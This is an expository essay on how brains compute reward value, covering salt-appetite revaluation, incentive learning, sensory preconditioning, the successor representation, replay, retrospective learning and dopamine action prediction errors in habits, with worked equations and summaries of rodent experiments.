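Berridge and his colleagues distinguish how much an animal enjoys a reward from how strongly a cue for it draws the animal in. They call the second quality incentive salience, or "wanting". Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the brain calculates it afresh each time the animal meets the cue:

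Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is the cue's incentive salience, r is the learned value of the reward that the cue immediately predicts, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what follows. The factor κ represents the relevant state of the body. It is 1 when that state is the same as in training, above 1 when an appetite has grown and below 1 when the animal is sated. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar.

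The model defines r̃ as κr in its multiplicative version and as r + log κ in its additive version. For the salt lever, with r = −1 and nothing of value afterwards, a κ of 5 gives −5 in the multiplicative version and about +0.61 in the additive one, using the natural logarithm. Multiplying by a positive number can make the lever more or less repellent but not attractive, so the additive version fits the experiment. A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the outcomes, making the most disgusting of three salt solutions the most attractive.

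In both versions, the stored value V(s) stays the same. If the model is right, the rat becomes attracted to the lever only because its current valuation of the lever has changed.

Earlier recordings had suggested a change of this kind. *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) reported that "wanting" for a cue could be recalculated from new signals about the body. In the salt experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats learned that one tone came before intensely salty water and another before sugar water. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that reward signals pass through on their way to action, fired strongly only to the tone for sugar. After the experimenters induced salt appetite, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt, even though the rats had not tasted salt again. The firing was not a by-product of approach,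 because a tone gives the rat nothing to approach. But a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the recordings left open whether the tone had changed from bad to good or only from neutral to good. The lever experiment gives clearer evidence of a change from bad to good, because the rats first fled the lever and then gnawed it.

Dayan and Berridge point out that the model describes the change but does not explain how a brain makes it. To apply the κ for salt, the brain has to know that the lever predicts salt. A stored value of −1 does not contain that information, because a lever that predicted a mild shock could have the same value. The model also needs separate values for the immediate reward and for everything after it, but a TD learner stores only their sum. The equation therefore depends on knowledge about outcomes that a model-free learner lacks.

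### Predicting the taste

Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have used a model-based calculation. The lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt, and the rat values that taste according to its current bodily state. If V(lever, body) = γ × r(salt, body), then a change in the body can reverse the sign of the lever's value at once, without changing the rat's knowledge that salt follows the lever. The sugar lever is unaffected because it predicts a different taste.

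Animals do learn which outcome a cue predicts as well as how good it is. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which blocking weakened when the outcome changed to a different one of equal value. The amount of reward was then as predicted, but its identity was not. (A later section takes up what animals can infer from a learned map of events.)

Knowing that salt is coming does not explain why the rat should want it. Every memory it had of intense salt was unpleasant, so a system that planned from remembered pleasures would have predicted disgust. Dayan and Berridge admit that nobody has yet written down an algorithm for this step, but they suggest that a fairly simple mechanism might be enough. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to act as a partial substitute for the thing it predicts. If the lever activates some of the same taste circuits as salt, it could become appealing when salt does. In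 a 1982 experiment they mention, rats without a neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that supports much of planning, still changed their response to learned salt cues when they needed salt, so the calculation does not seem to require elaborate foresight.

Steven Byrnes develops this possibility in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. He divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely innate. The learning part sends the innate part many specific predictions, such as "salt is about to arrive". On his account, this prediction is the same before and after the injection, but the innate part responds to it differently. It treats the prediction as bad when the body has enough salt, but when the body is short of salt, it treats the prediction as good and encourages whatever the rat is thinking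 of doing.

Such a circuit could have evolved because a lack of salt can kill an animal before it learns the cure by trial and error. This account fills the gap that Dayan and Berridge left, but it also implies that an animal should be able to revalue a cue immediately only if the need has a suitable innate circuit and the brain signals the outcome to that circuit. Byrnes objects to the label "model-based" because it covers both this fixed wiring and the learned knowledge that people use to plan.

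He is not certain of his own explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point and eaten slightly salty food at the time. If so, a sufficiently flexible stored value might have generalised from that experience to strong salt and severe need. He thinks this less likely but worth testing. If it were true, the rats would have learned from ordinary prediction errors that salt is good when they are short of it, long before they saw the lever.

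### Dopamine responses to salt and to its cue

All these explanations leave open whether dopamine neurons take part in the sudden change. Their responses to rewards do depend on the body's state. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that sodium deficiency altered how rats' dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt (*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*). Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between them (*Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*). Dopamine release quickly changed to match the rats' new preferences.

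In *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in rats' nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons. After the rats lost sodium, their dopamine response to salt changed even though they had never experienced salt in that state. A dopamine response to the cue, however, developed only after extensive experience of salt as pleasant. Once learned, that response appeared only when the rats needed sodium.

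This result fits TD learning better than an immediate recalculation of the cue's value, at least for the brief dopamine signal. It is also hard to reconcile with any theory in which a burst of dopamine at the lever's first appearance caused the rats to approach. The increased Fos in the ventral tegmental area doesn't resolve this, because Fos accumulates slowly and doesn't show how much dopamine a neuron released at a particular moment. The approach may depend on other pathways, such as the one through the ventral pallidum, or the two laboratories may have gotten different results because they trained the rats differently. Recording dopamine release during the lever experiment would help to distinguish between these explanations.

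### Rats that had to taste first

In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, thirsty rats were much slower to act on their needs. As Byrnes describes the work, the rats learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would now have been more useful than dry pellets.

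Other rats had previously received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, in sessions without a lever or chain. In the same test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, because the animal has to find out by experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state. The same applies when an outcome is made less valuable, which is called outcome devaluation. Rats that had learned to press for food when hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had already eaten that food while full.

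Tasting the sugar water while thirsty could produce an ordinary prediction error, since it was better than the rats expected. But that error was about the drink. The lever was absent, and the rats had never obtained sugar water by pressing it while thirsty. They must have combined what they learned about the drink with their knowledge that the lever produced it. So a preference for an action can change without a prediction error about that action, even in the experiments where animals need fresh experience.

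The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Robinson and Berridge stress that their lever was a Pavlovian cue, meaning the salt arrived whatever the rat did. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to act to get their reward, which psychologists call instrumental learning. Perhaps the brain revalues cues immediately but relies on memories of past enjoyment to value actions.

Byrnes suspects that time and distance matter more. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. In the other experiments, a rat had to press, walk to where the food or drink appeared and open a flap. He proposes that the specific predictions that reach the innate circuits fade quickly over such delays, while a general prediction that things will go well extends much further back in time.

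Balleine's first study, from 1992, contains an unplanned test. Without incentive learning, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry did the reverse. Opening the flap also leads to food, yet it matched the rats' current need at once. The smell of food near the flap might have been responsible, but according to Byrnes, a planned experiment in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning mattered less for an action with an almost immediate consequence than for an action earlier in the sequence.

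A similar gradient exists among Pavlovian cues. Dayan and Berridge report that a cue paired directly with food loses its appeal soon after the food is devalued, while a cue that gained its appeal from another cue is less affected. This counts against the idea that cues and actions simply follow different rules. The multiplicative version of Zhang and colleagues' equation produces such a gradient because κ acts only on the immediate reward. When one cue is followed by a second cue and then sugar, a larger κ raises the value of the second cue but not the first.

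Uncertainty could also explain the gradient. Dayan and Berridge describe a proposal that rats can work out an outcome's new value but are unsure of it because their bodily state is unfamiliar. Until they taste the outcome, they rely on older, more certain stored values. Each further step between an action and its outcome could add uncertainty, so this proposal also predicts that earlier actions will change more slowly. Adding a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt in Robinson and Berridge's Pavlovian procedure would separate the two explanations. If delay explains the gradient, the rats' sudden attraction should weaken. The experimenters would have to check that the rats had still learned the association, because a gap also makes it harder to learn.

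The choice of salt may not be important. Byrnes says that rats working for salt water have also needed incentive learning. A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas seems to be an exception, because rats short of salt immediately pressed a lever more often. For some rats, the lever had produced salt water and plain water had come without any action. For others, it was the other way round. Both groups pressed equally often. Their need for salt had made them more active in a place where they had tasted it, but had not led them to choose the action that produced it.

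Previous experience can also hide the need for incentive learning. When experimenters used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats pressed for it without special pretraining. Dickinson and Balleine attributed this to its tasting like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. To claim that an animal revalued an outcome without experience, we therefore need to know what it had experienced before the experiment.

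Byrnes has since qualified the delay explanation, at least for people. He had used Dickinson's story of getting sick after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine. The next day, Dickinson went looking for more watermelon and felt ill only when he got close to it. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes notes that after Dickinson tried to eat it and gagged, even thinking about watermelon from far away would presumably have made him feel ill. Some bodily predictions must therefore extend further into the future than the original proposal implied.

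### A changed value or a changed reward function

The rats' reward function, the rule that determines how rewarding each outcome is, can be written as r(salt, body). The injection then changed only the body input, and the rule stayed the same. If we instead write the rule as r(salt), the injection changed the rule itself, because the same salt went from −1 to +1. The first description is more useful here because it also covers the rats' return towards avoidance when they recovered their sodium, without requiring them to learn a new rule and then unlearn it.

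Some changes do not reverse so easily. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned that two successive cues came before sugar and then received repeated large doses of amphetamine. A month later, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded more strongly to the second cue, the one nearest the sugar. Another dose just before the test had a similar effect, and the two effects added together. The lasting effect suggests that the drug had changed how the brain converts learned predictions into "wanting", without further learning about the cues. If this also happens in drug addiction, as Berridge argues, a person could come to want a drug more without ever finding it better than expected. That would meet the definition of value drift, whereas salt appetite doesn't, because it is temporary.

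Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2014, builds the body into the reward function of an artificial agent. The agent has an internal state H, such as its sodium level, and an ideal level H*. Its drive D measures the distance between them, and the reward for an outcome K is the amount by which that outcome reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

For example, drive could be the squared distance from an ideal level of 10, with reward equal to the drop in drive. At the ideal level, a drink that adds 2 overshoots and earns 0 − 4 = −4. With the same function, the drink earns 36 − 16 = +20 at a level of 4.

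Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Their simulated rats estimated K from taste, chose between solutions and updated the value of each choice by its reward prediction error. When short of sodium, they came to prefer sodium to potassium, as real rats do, and their prediction errors resembled dopamine recordings. The simulated rats liked lithium as much as sodium, as real rats do, but this followed from the assumption that the two tastes start with the same estimated effect on the body.

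These agents would not reproduce the Dead Sea salt experiment, because the stored value of a choice in their equations changes only after the agent makes that choice. An agent that had learned a value of −4 for the drink while its sodium was at the ideal level would still hold that value after losing sodium. If it happened to take the drink, the prediction error would be 20 − (−4) = 24, and the stored value would rise quickly. It would behave like Dickinson and Balleine's rats. To behave like Robinson and Berridge's rats, it would have to calculate r(H, K) for the drink before choosing. It could then reverse its behaviour in a state it had never been in, without further training.

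A designer could go further and let an agent choose its own reward function. Suppose it always pursues the goal from which it expects the largest prediction errors, positive or negative, since large errors mean there is much to learn. It would need a record of how large its past errors were, because its best estimate of the next reward implies that positive and negative errors will average to zero. If it starts with the tone and pellet from the first section, then once the pellet is fully predictable, it will switch to any goal that still brings surprises.

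For such an agent, the absence of a prediction error causes the goal to change. The pellet's stored value stays accurate, and the agent could return to the pellet if its selection rule changed. Under this rule, the agent could also abandon the pellet for the coin-flip reward from the first section and never leave, because that reward never stops producing errors. It could avoid this by choosing goals by how fast its errors are shrinking, but it would then lose interest in the coin too once it knew the odds.

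## Sensory preconditioning and replay, where cues gain value without being paired with reward

In sensory preconditioning, an animal looks for food in response to a cue that has never come before food or anything else it cares about. First, the experimenter presents two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone (A) and then a click (B), without any reward. Next, the experimenter presents B without A and follows it with food, until the animal goes to the food port whenever it hears B. Finally, the experimenter presents A alone, without food, and the animal still goes to the port. Experiments often include a second pair of cues, C and then D, as a comparison. Food never follows D, so an animal that responds more to A than to C must have learned in the first stage which cue came before which.

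### No reward error for A, but an error about what follows it

Under the temporal-difference (TD) rule, A's stored value stays at zero throughout. In the first stage there is no reward and neither cue has any value, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the error on the step from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. In the second stage the food raises V(B) towards 1, but the rule updates only states the animal passes through, and A is absent. V(A) is therefore still 0 at the test, and the animal should ignore A. The experimenter has to present A alone at the test because, if B followed it, the error would be 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and A would begin to gain value from a prediction error.

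In the first stage, however, the animal can still be wrong about which cue comes next. Let T(A,B) be its estimate of the probability that B follows A. When B does follow, the state prediction error is 1 − T(A,B), and the learner corrects a fraction η of it:

T(A,B) ← T(A,B) + η(1 − T(A,B))

If η is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, the error is 1 on the first pairing and 0.02 on the twelfth, and the estimate ends at 0.99. Once food has given B a value of 1, the learner can calculate

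V(A) = γ × T(A,B) × V(B) = 0.9 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.89

The learner needed a state prediction error to learn that B follows A and a reward prediction error to learn that B is worth 1, but it didn't need a reward prediction error about A.

### Dopamine release in all three stages

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in 14 rats throughout this procedure. They measured it in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, which also receives dopamine.

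At first, all four neutral cues triggered similar amounts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The responses shrank over twelve trials, as they would if the neurons responded only to novelty. But they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not (p = 0.0006). The dorsomedial striatum showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

Two further groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order of the cues after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine responses to B and D, which had almost disappeared by then, returned on the first reversed trial. In six others, they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D were familiar and still came second, but the dopamine response to them rose again, this time over several seconds. The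 rats must have been expecting a particular cue rather than just any second cue.

When Costa and colleagues then paired B with food, the dopamine response at the same sites in the nucleus accumbens shifted from the food towards B, as a reward prediction error does.

The final test gave less clear results. The six control rats spent more time at the food port during A than during C (p = 0.031, which in this test means that all six did so), but their dopamine responses to A and C did not differ (p = 0.326). If dopamine release reflected the inferred reward, A should have produced the larger response. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes earlier recordings in which dopamine neurons did respond to a preconditioned cue. Costa and colleagues suggest that release may follow a different time course from the neurons' firing, or that the cues had too much in common to produce different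 amounts of release.

Before the test, the experimenters suppressed activity in the other eight rats' lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that animals need for this kind of inference. These rats did not reliably prefer A to C, and their dopamine response to A was smaller than the controls' (p = 0.043), so some of the controls' response may have come from inference. This evidence comes from few rats and is close to the threshold for significance, which makes it much weaker than that from the first stage, where three groups of rats showed the same result.

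### Supplying and removing the error

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine helps link two neutral cues. In 2017 Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory tested whether it does by combining sensory preconditioning with blocking. Rats first learned, over 16 pairings, that cue A came before cue B. Then A appeared together with one of two new cues, X or Y, on each trial, and B still followed. Blocking should have kept the rats from learning much about X or Y.

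In 18 rats, a laser activated dopamine neurons for two seconds as B began after A and X. On trials with Y, the laser came on two to three minutes late, too late to matter. In 19 control rats, the neurons did not respond to the laser. All the rats then learned over four days that sugar pellets followed B.

At the test, the control rats went to the food port equally rarely for X and Y, so blocking also occurs between cues that have no value. The stimulated rats responded more to X than to Y (p = 0.006). The link they had formed between X and B had lasted through four days of training with B alone.

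The laboratory also tested what X made these rats expect. Five of them ate sugar pellets just before an injection that made them ill, and five others ate the pellets about six hours after the injection. The first group then responded less to X. A stored value for X would not have changed, because X had never come before the illness. The rats must have gone to the port because X led them to expect the pellets.

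Suppressing dopamine neurons had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, the laboratory did this for 2.5 seconds during the transition from one neutral cue to the next, and the 17 rats later responded less to that first cue than to a cue from an undisturbed pair (p = 0.012). Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, obtained a similar result with drugs that block dopamine receptors, given before the neutral pairings. They later used a mild shock in place of food, so the effect is not confined to learning that ends in a reward.

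The laboratory's follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested whether the stimulation had also given X a value of its own. Animals usually work to switch on a cue with such value, even after the experimenter has made the associated reward unpleasant. The experiment repeated the blocking design with sixteen rats, eight of which received effective stimulation. The rats could then press one lever to turn on X and another to turn on Y. The stimulated rats pressed no more for X than for Y, although they did press for B, and they went to the food port when X was presented alone.

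The two explanations predicted opposite results in a second experiment. Rats that experience 48 pairings of A and B, instead of the usual 12, show less preconditioning, probably because they come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone. If dopamine strengthens the link between cues, stimulation should produce this overlearning effect after only 12 pairings. If dopamine adds value, stimulated rats should respond more to A. The 14 control rats preferred A to C, but the 14 stimulated rats showed no preference. In a third experiment, even 280 trials in which stimulation followed a cue did not make rats press more for that cue.

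These lever tests gave null results, some from groups of only six or eight rats, so they could have missed a small value. Dopamine stimulation can have value. The same rats pressed a lever to receive it, and other researchers have given a cue value by repeatedly pairing the cue with stimulation that no outside event followed. The finding may therefore hold only for short bursts of stimulation between two outside events. *Preconditioned cues have no value* similarly argues that, in sensory preconditioning without stimulation, A stores no value of its own and the animal infers A's value from one stored further along the chain.

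### The successor representation

Calculating a value one step at a time becomes slow when the chain of events is long. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, offers a shortcut. For each pair of states it stores M(s,s′), the discounted number of times the learner expects to visit s′ after starting in s, counting the start itself. It stores the immediate reward in each state, R(s′), separately. The value of a state is then

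V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

Suppose a rat always walks from a door through a corridor to a room, where the trial ends, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Starting state | M to door | M to corridor | M to room | Value if the room is empty | Value if the room holds food worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

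Now someone places the rat directly in the room and feeds it there. Only R(room) changes, but the values of the door and the corridor immediately rise to 8.1 and 9. Under the TD rule, the rat would have to walk the route again before either value changed.

The learner still needs errors to learn M and R. It corrects M when the sequence of states differs from what it expected, and it corrects R when the reward in a state differs from what it expected. Once it has learned M, though, the door's value can rise without any error at the door.

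The shortcut fails when the route changes. If the rat starts in the corridor and finds that it now leads to an empty yard, the corridor's value falls to 0. But M(door, room) remains 0.81 until the rat sets out from the door again, so the door keeps its value of 8.1. A learner that stored single steps and recombined them would lower the door's value immediately.

The successor representation can reproduce sensory preconditioning, depending on how the learner records the food. If the learner counts the food as a reward at B, then R(B) = 1, M(A,B) = 0.9 and V(A) = 0.9. If it treats the food as a separate state, M(A, food) is 0 because food has never followed A, and V(A) stays at 0. Costa and colleagues think a model that includes something like successor representations could explain the dopamine responses to neutral cues, but their recordings do not show whether the rats treat the food as a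 reward at B or as a separate state.

### Replay

Stored values can also change between experiences. Around 1990 Richard Sutton designed Dyna, a reinforcement-learning method in which a program records its steps and applies the TD rule to remembered steps as well as new ones.

After the second stage of preconditioning, V(A) is 0 and V(B) is 1. The program then replays the step from A to B, which brought no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and V(A) rises to 0.45. A second replay gives an error of 0.45 and raises V(A) to 0.675, and a third gives an error of 0.225 and raises it to 0.79. The errors shrink as V(A) approaches 0.9, the value at which replaying this step would no longer change it.

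The step from A to B produced no TD error when it happened, but replaying it produces a large one because V(B) has since risen. The table compares this learner with two others, assuming that both have fully learned the link from A to B and that the successor learner counts the food as a reward at B.

| Stage | V(A), TD rule alone | V(A), TD rule with replay | V(A), successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
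| After A and B have been paired | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After B gains a value of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After three replays of A then B | 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| After B's value drops to 0, without more replay | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |

The last row shows a drawback of storing the result, which is that A keeps the value it gained through replay after B has lost its own. Only more replay or new experience will remove it. Replay can also spread a mistake. If B no longer follows A but the learner has not learned this, each replay still pushes V(A) towards 0.9.

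People seem to do something similar. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) taught volunteers a task with two successive choices, then changed the rewards for the second choice without letting them repeat the first. Many later changed their first choice too. A distracting task made this less likely, and a short rest helped, as expected if people use spare moments for replay. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains during a similar task. People whose brain activity during rest showed more signs of replaying earlier states were more likely to revise their choices afterwards. This is a correlation, so replay may not have caused the revision.

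Replay might also explain the behaviour of the preconditioned rats. When B comes before food, it could remind a rat of A, and the rat could then associate the memory of A with the food. The illness experiment does not exclude this, because the rats had two days between the last injection and the test to replay events with the pellets' new value. The lever tests are harder to reconcile with replay of the Dyna kind, because the rats did not work to switch on the preconditioned cues, as they should have if replay had given those cues a stored value.

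### Learning what came before a reward

The learners described so far all predict forwards, from a cue to whatever follows it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for events that came before rewards more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning and does not report a reward prediction error. The animal then obtains a forward prediction from Bayes' rule:

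P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × (rate of rewards / rate of cues)

Suppose a cue comes before every reward, but only one cue in ten is followed by a reward. The backward association, from reward to cue, is 1, and the forward prediction, from cue to reward, is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the rewards stop, the forward prediction falls to 0, but the backward association stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

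Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice on which the two theories disagreed, and found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens matched their own theory. In the simplest test, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. A reward prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

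In another test, two cues came in sequence before a reward, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. A standard TD model predicts that the mice would fail to learn and that dopamine would dip at the first cue. Every mouse learned, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a TD model's predictions depend on how it divides time into states, and that they could not rule out every division. Their own theory also includes prediction errors, but these concern how often events occur.

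Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) challenged the backward account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* by giving trained mice extra rewards. When no cue preceded the extra rewards, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. This difference is a problem for the backward account because in both cases many rewards came without the original cue before them. Qian and colleagues argue that a TD model can explain the difference if it represents the time between trials suitably. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interpreted the result as confirming TD errors against the recent challenges.

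Other experiments with extra rewards support the opposite conclusion. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, each of two cues came before a different food, and the experimenters also gave one of the foods without any cue. A model that learns causal relationships fitted the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model.

In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) answer Qian and colleagues by suggesting that mice treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, so the second cue would protect the first cue's association with the reward. Each side can explain the other's result by adding an assumption. Qian and colleagues add one about the time between trials, and Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues add one about generalisation between cues.

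The preprint also reports a new test in which two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. The experimenters then stopped rewarding A. One group of mice now heard only A, while another still received rewards after B. Both groups stopped licking in response to A. After a further period in which neither tone was rewarded, the experimenters rewarded both again. The first group resumed licking in response to A within a few trials. The second group relearned about as slowly as it had first learned, and 40 per cent of its mice never resumed.

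A third group had five daily sessions of unrewarded A, then sessions with B and its rewards but without A. These mice also relearned A slowly, so their association seems to have weakened while A was absent, as in backward blocking. In a version of the second group's training, suppressing dopamine neurons for five seconds at each reward preserved the fast relearning.

A simple backward rule shows how the association could weaken. Let P be the learner's estimate of how often A came before a reward. After a reward without A, the learner changes P by α(0 − P). If P starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, ten such rewards reduce it to 0.17. The term in brackets is still a prediction error, but it concerns what came before the reward, so it would be just as large if the learner had fully expected the reward.

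Slow relearning is indirect evidence that the mice lost a memory, since they may have kept it but used it less readily. Jeong and colleagues compared their theory with models in which mice store separate memories for the different contexts they infer. One of these models reproduced the difference between the first two groups, but such models predict that the third group would relearn quickly, because its mice had the same early sessions as the first group.

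*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* poses a different problem for standard TD models. In mice, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so six rewards spread over an hour should produce about as much learning as sixty in the same hour. A TD learner could match this by increasing its learning rate in proportion to the interval, but the standard rule doesn't include that adjustment.

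## Habits, where repetition strengthens an action whatever its reward

A habit may grow from errors in predicting the animal's own next action, much as the rats in sensory preconditioning learned from errors in predicting the next event. This could happen even if every reward arrives exactly as predicted. Edward Thorndike, one of the first psychologists to study animal learning in the laboratory, proposed that animals repeat actions because they led to good outcomes (the law of effect) and, separately, because they have taken them before (the law of exercise).

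### A habit rule without a reward term

Many modern models treat a habit as a product of reward learning, in which the animal picks the action with the highest stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, returned to an older view, in which a stimulus triggers a habit directly and the animal doesn't evaluate the outcome. In their model, taking an action strengthens it. For a situation s, a rule of this kind is

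H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α(1 − H(s,a)) for the chosen action

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) − αH(s,a) for every other action

H is the strength of the habit and α is the learning rate. The rule does not include reward. The term 1 − H(s,a) is the action prediction error for the chosen action, which is large when the action was unusual in that situation and shrinks as the action becomes routine.

Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever and pulling a chain each bring a pellet worth 1. Its stored value for each action is 1, so neither produces a reward prediction error. Both habit strengths start at 0.5, α is 0.1, and the experimenter removes the chain for twenty trials.

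| Lever press | Reward prediction error | Action prediction error | Lever habit afterwards | Chain habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

If the rat chooses in proportion to habit strength, it will press the lever 94 per cent of the time when the chain is available again, even though pulling the chain brings an equal reward.

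Even without the experimenter's interference, such a rat would come to prefer one action. If p is the probability of choosing the lever and h is the strength of the lever habit, h changes on average by α(p − h). For a rat guided only by habit, p equals h, so the average change is zero. Each choice still moves h, however. New rewards kept the coin-flip learner in the first section near the correct value, but they don't correct a habit, so h drifts until one action has practically all the strength. Two rats that start at 0.5 and receive identical rewards can therefore end up with opposite and permanent preferences.

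*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposes that some dopamine neurons signal the action prediction error while others signal the reward prediction error. The model has a goal-directed system, which estimates what reward an action would bring, and a habit system, which estimates what the animal usually does in that situation. The model combines these estimates by Bayes' theorem, giving more weight to the more certain one. Early in training the habit system is very uncertain, so the goal-directed system makes most of the choices. As the animal repeats those choices, the habit system learns to predict them.

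This explains how an animal can keep working for food it no longer wants. Suppose a hungry rat has settled on four presses a minute, then eats its fill. Food now has no value to it, so the goal-directed estimate of the best rate drops to zero, while the habitual estimate is still four. If both estimates follow normal distributions with equal variance, the rat makes two presses a minute. If the habit's variance is only a quarter of the goal-directed variance, it makes 3.2, almost as many as before. The habit will then weaken, because 3.2 presses are fewer than the habitual four. This action prediction error of −0.8 would be the same whether or not any food arrived.

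### Action prediction errors in mice

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a brain computes such an error. In the study's task, a thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of rapid, overlapping tones. One side port gave water if most of the tones were low (5–10 kHz), and the other did if most were high (20–40 kHz).

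Greenstreet and colleagues focused on the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a deep brain region that receives dopamine. They destroyed this area in 11 mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never performed as well. Destroying only the area's dopamine supply had the same effects (9 mice and 5 controls) and did not slow the animals' movements. In trained mice, temporarily silencing the tail impaired performance, but silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

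A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine release in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This also happened when the experimenters omitted the sound and when the mouse explored an open arena. The response shrank as the mice learned the task (p = 0.006, nine mice), and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline, so the signal did not reflect movement alone. The response was also smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had made the last time it heard the same sound.

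The experimenters then made a familiar action unpredictable again by replacing the sound for one side with white noise after 150 trials of one session. The mice had to make the same turn as before but had no habit of making it in response to that noise. The dopamine response to the turn rose (p = 0.01, six mice). White noise produced no significant response when mice heard it in the open arena, so its novelty alone does not explain the rise. In the ventral striatum, where dopamine release behaved like a reward prediction error, the response to the white noise was smaller than to the familiar sound, because the mice had not yet learned that the noise predicted water.

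Changing the reward did not significantly change dopamine release in the tail of the striatum. On random trials the experimenters tripled the water or withheld it, and in other sessions one port gave triple the water from the hundredth trial onwards. Release in the ventral striatum changed each time as a reward prediction error should. The result for the tail is slightly weaker because Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings, aimed at the tail, had shown responses to reward. The exclusions were probably right, since microscopy confirmed that the optical fibre had missed the tail in all six of the mice they checked, but they did not check the other two.

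To test whether the signal causes learning, the experimenters stimulated dopamine release in one hemisphere as the mouse poked the central port, on trials in which the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice chose that side more and more often (p < 0.001 at the higher light intensity). The stimulation did not alter the choice on the same trial, so it had not simply pushed the mouse to one side. Stimulation at the side port, after the choice, had no effect. The mice did not prefer or avoid places where they received stimulation. Natural variation in the signal was also consistent with a role in learning, though in very few animals. After a larger response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice (four mice) and followed a more similar path (six mice).

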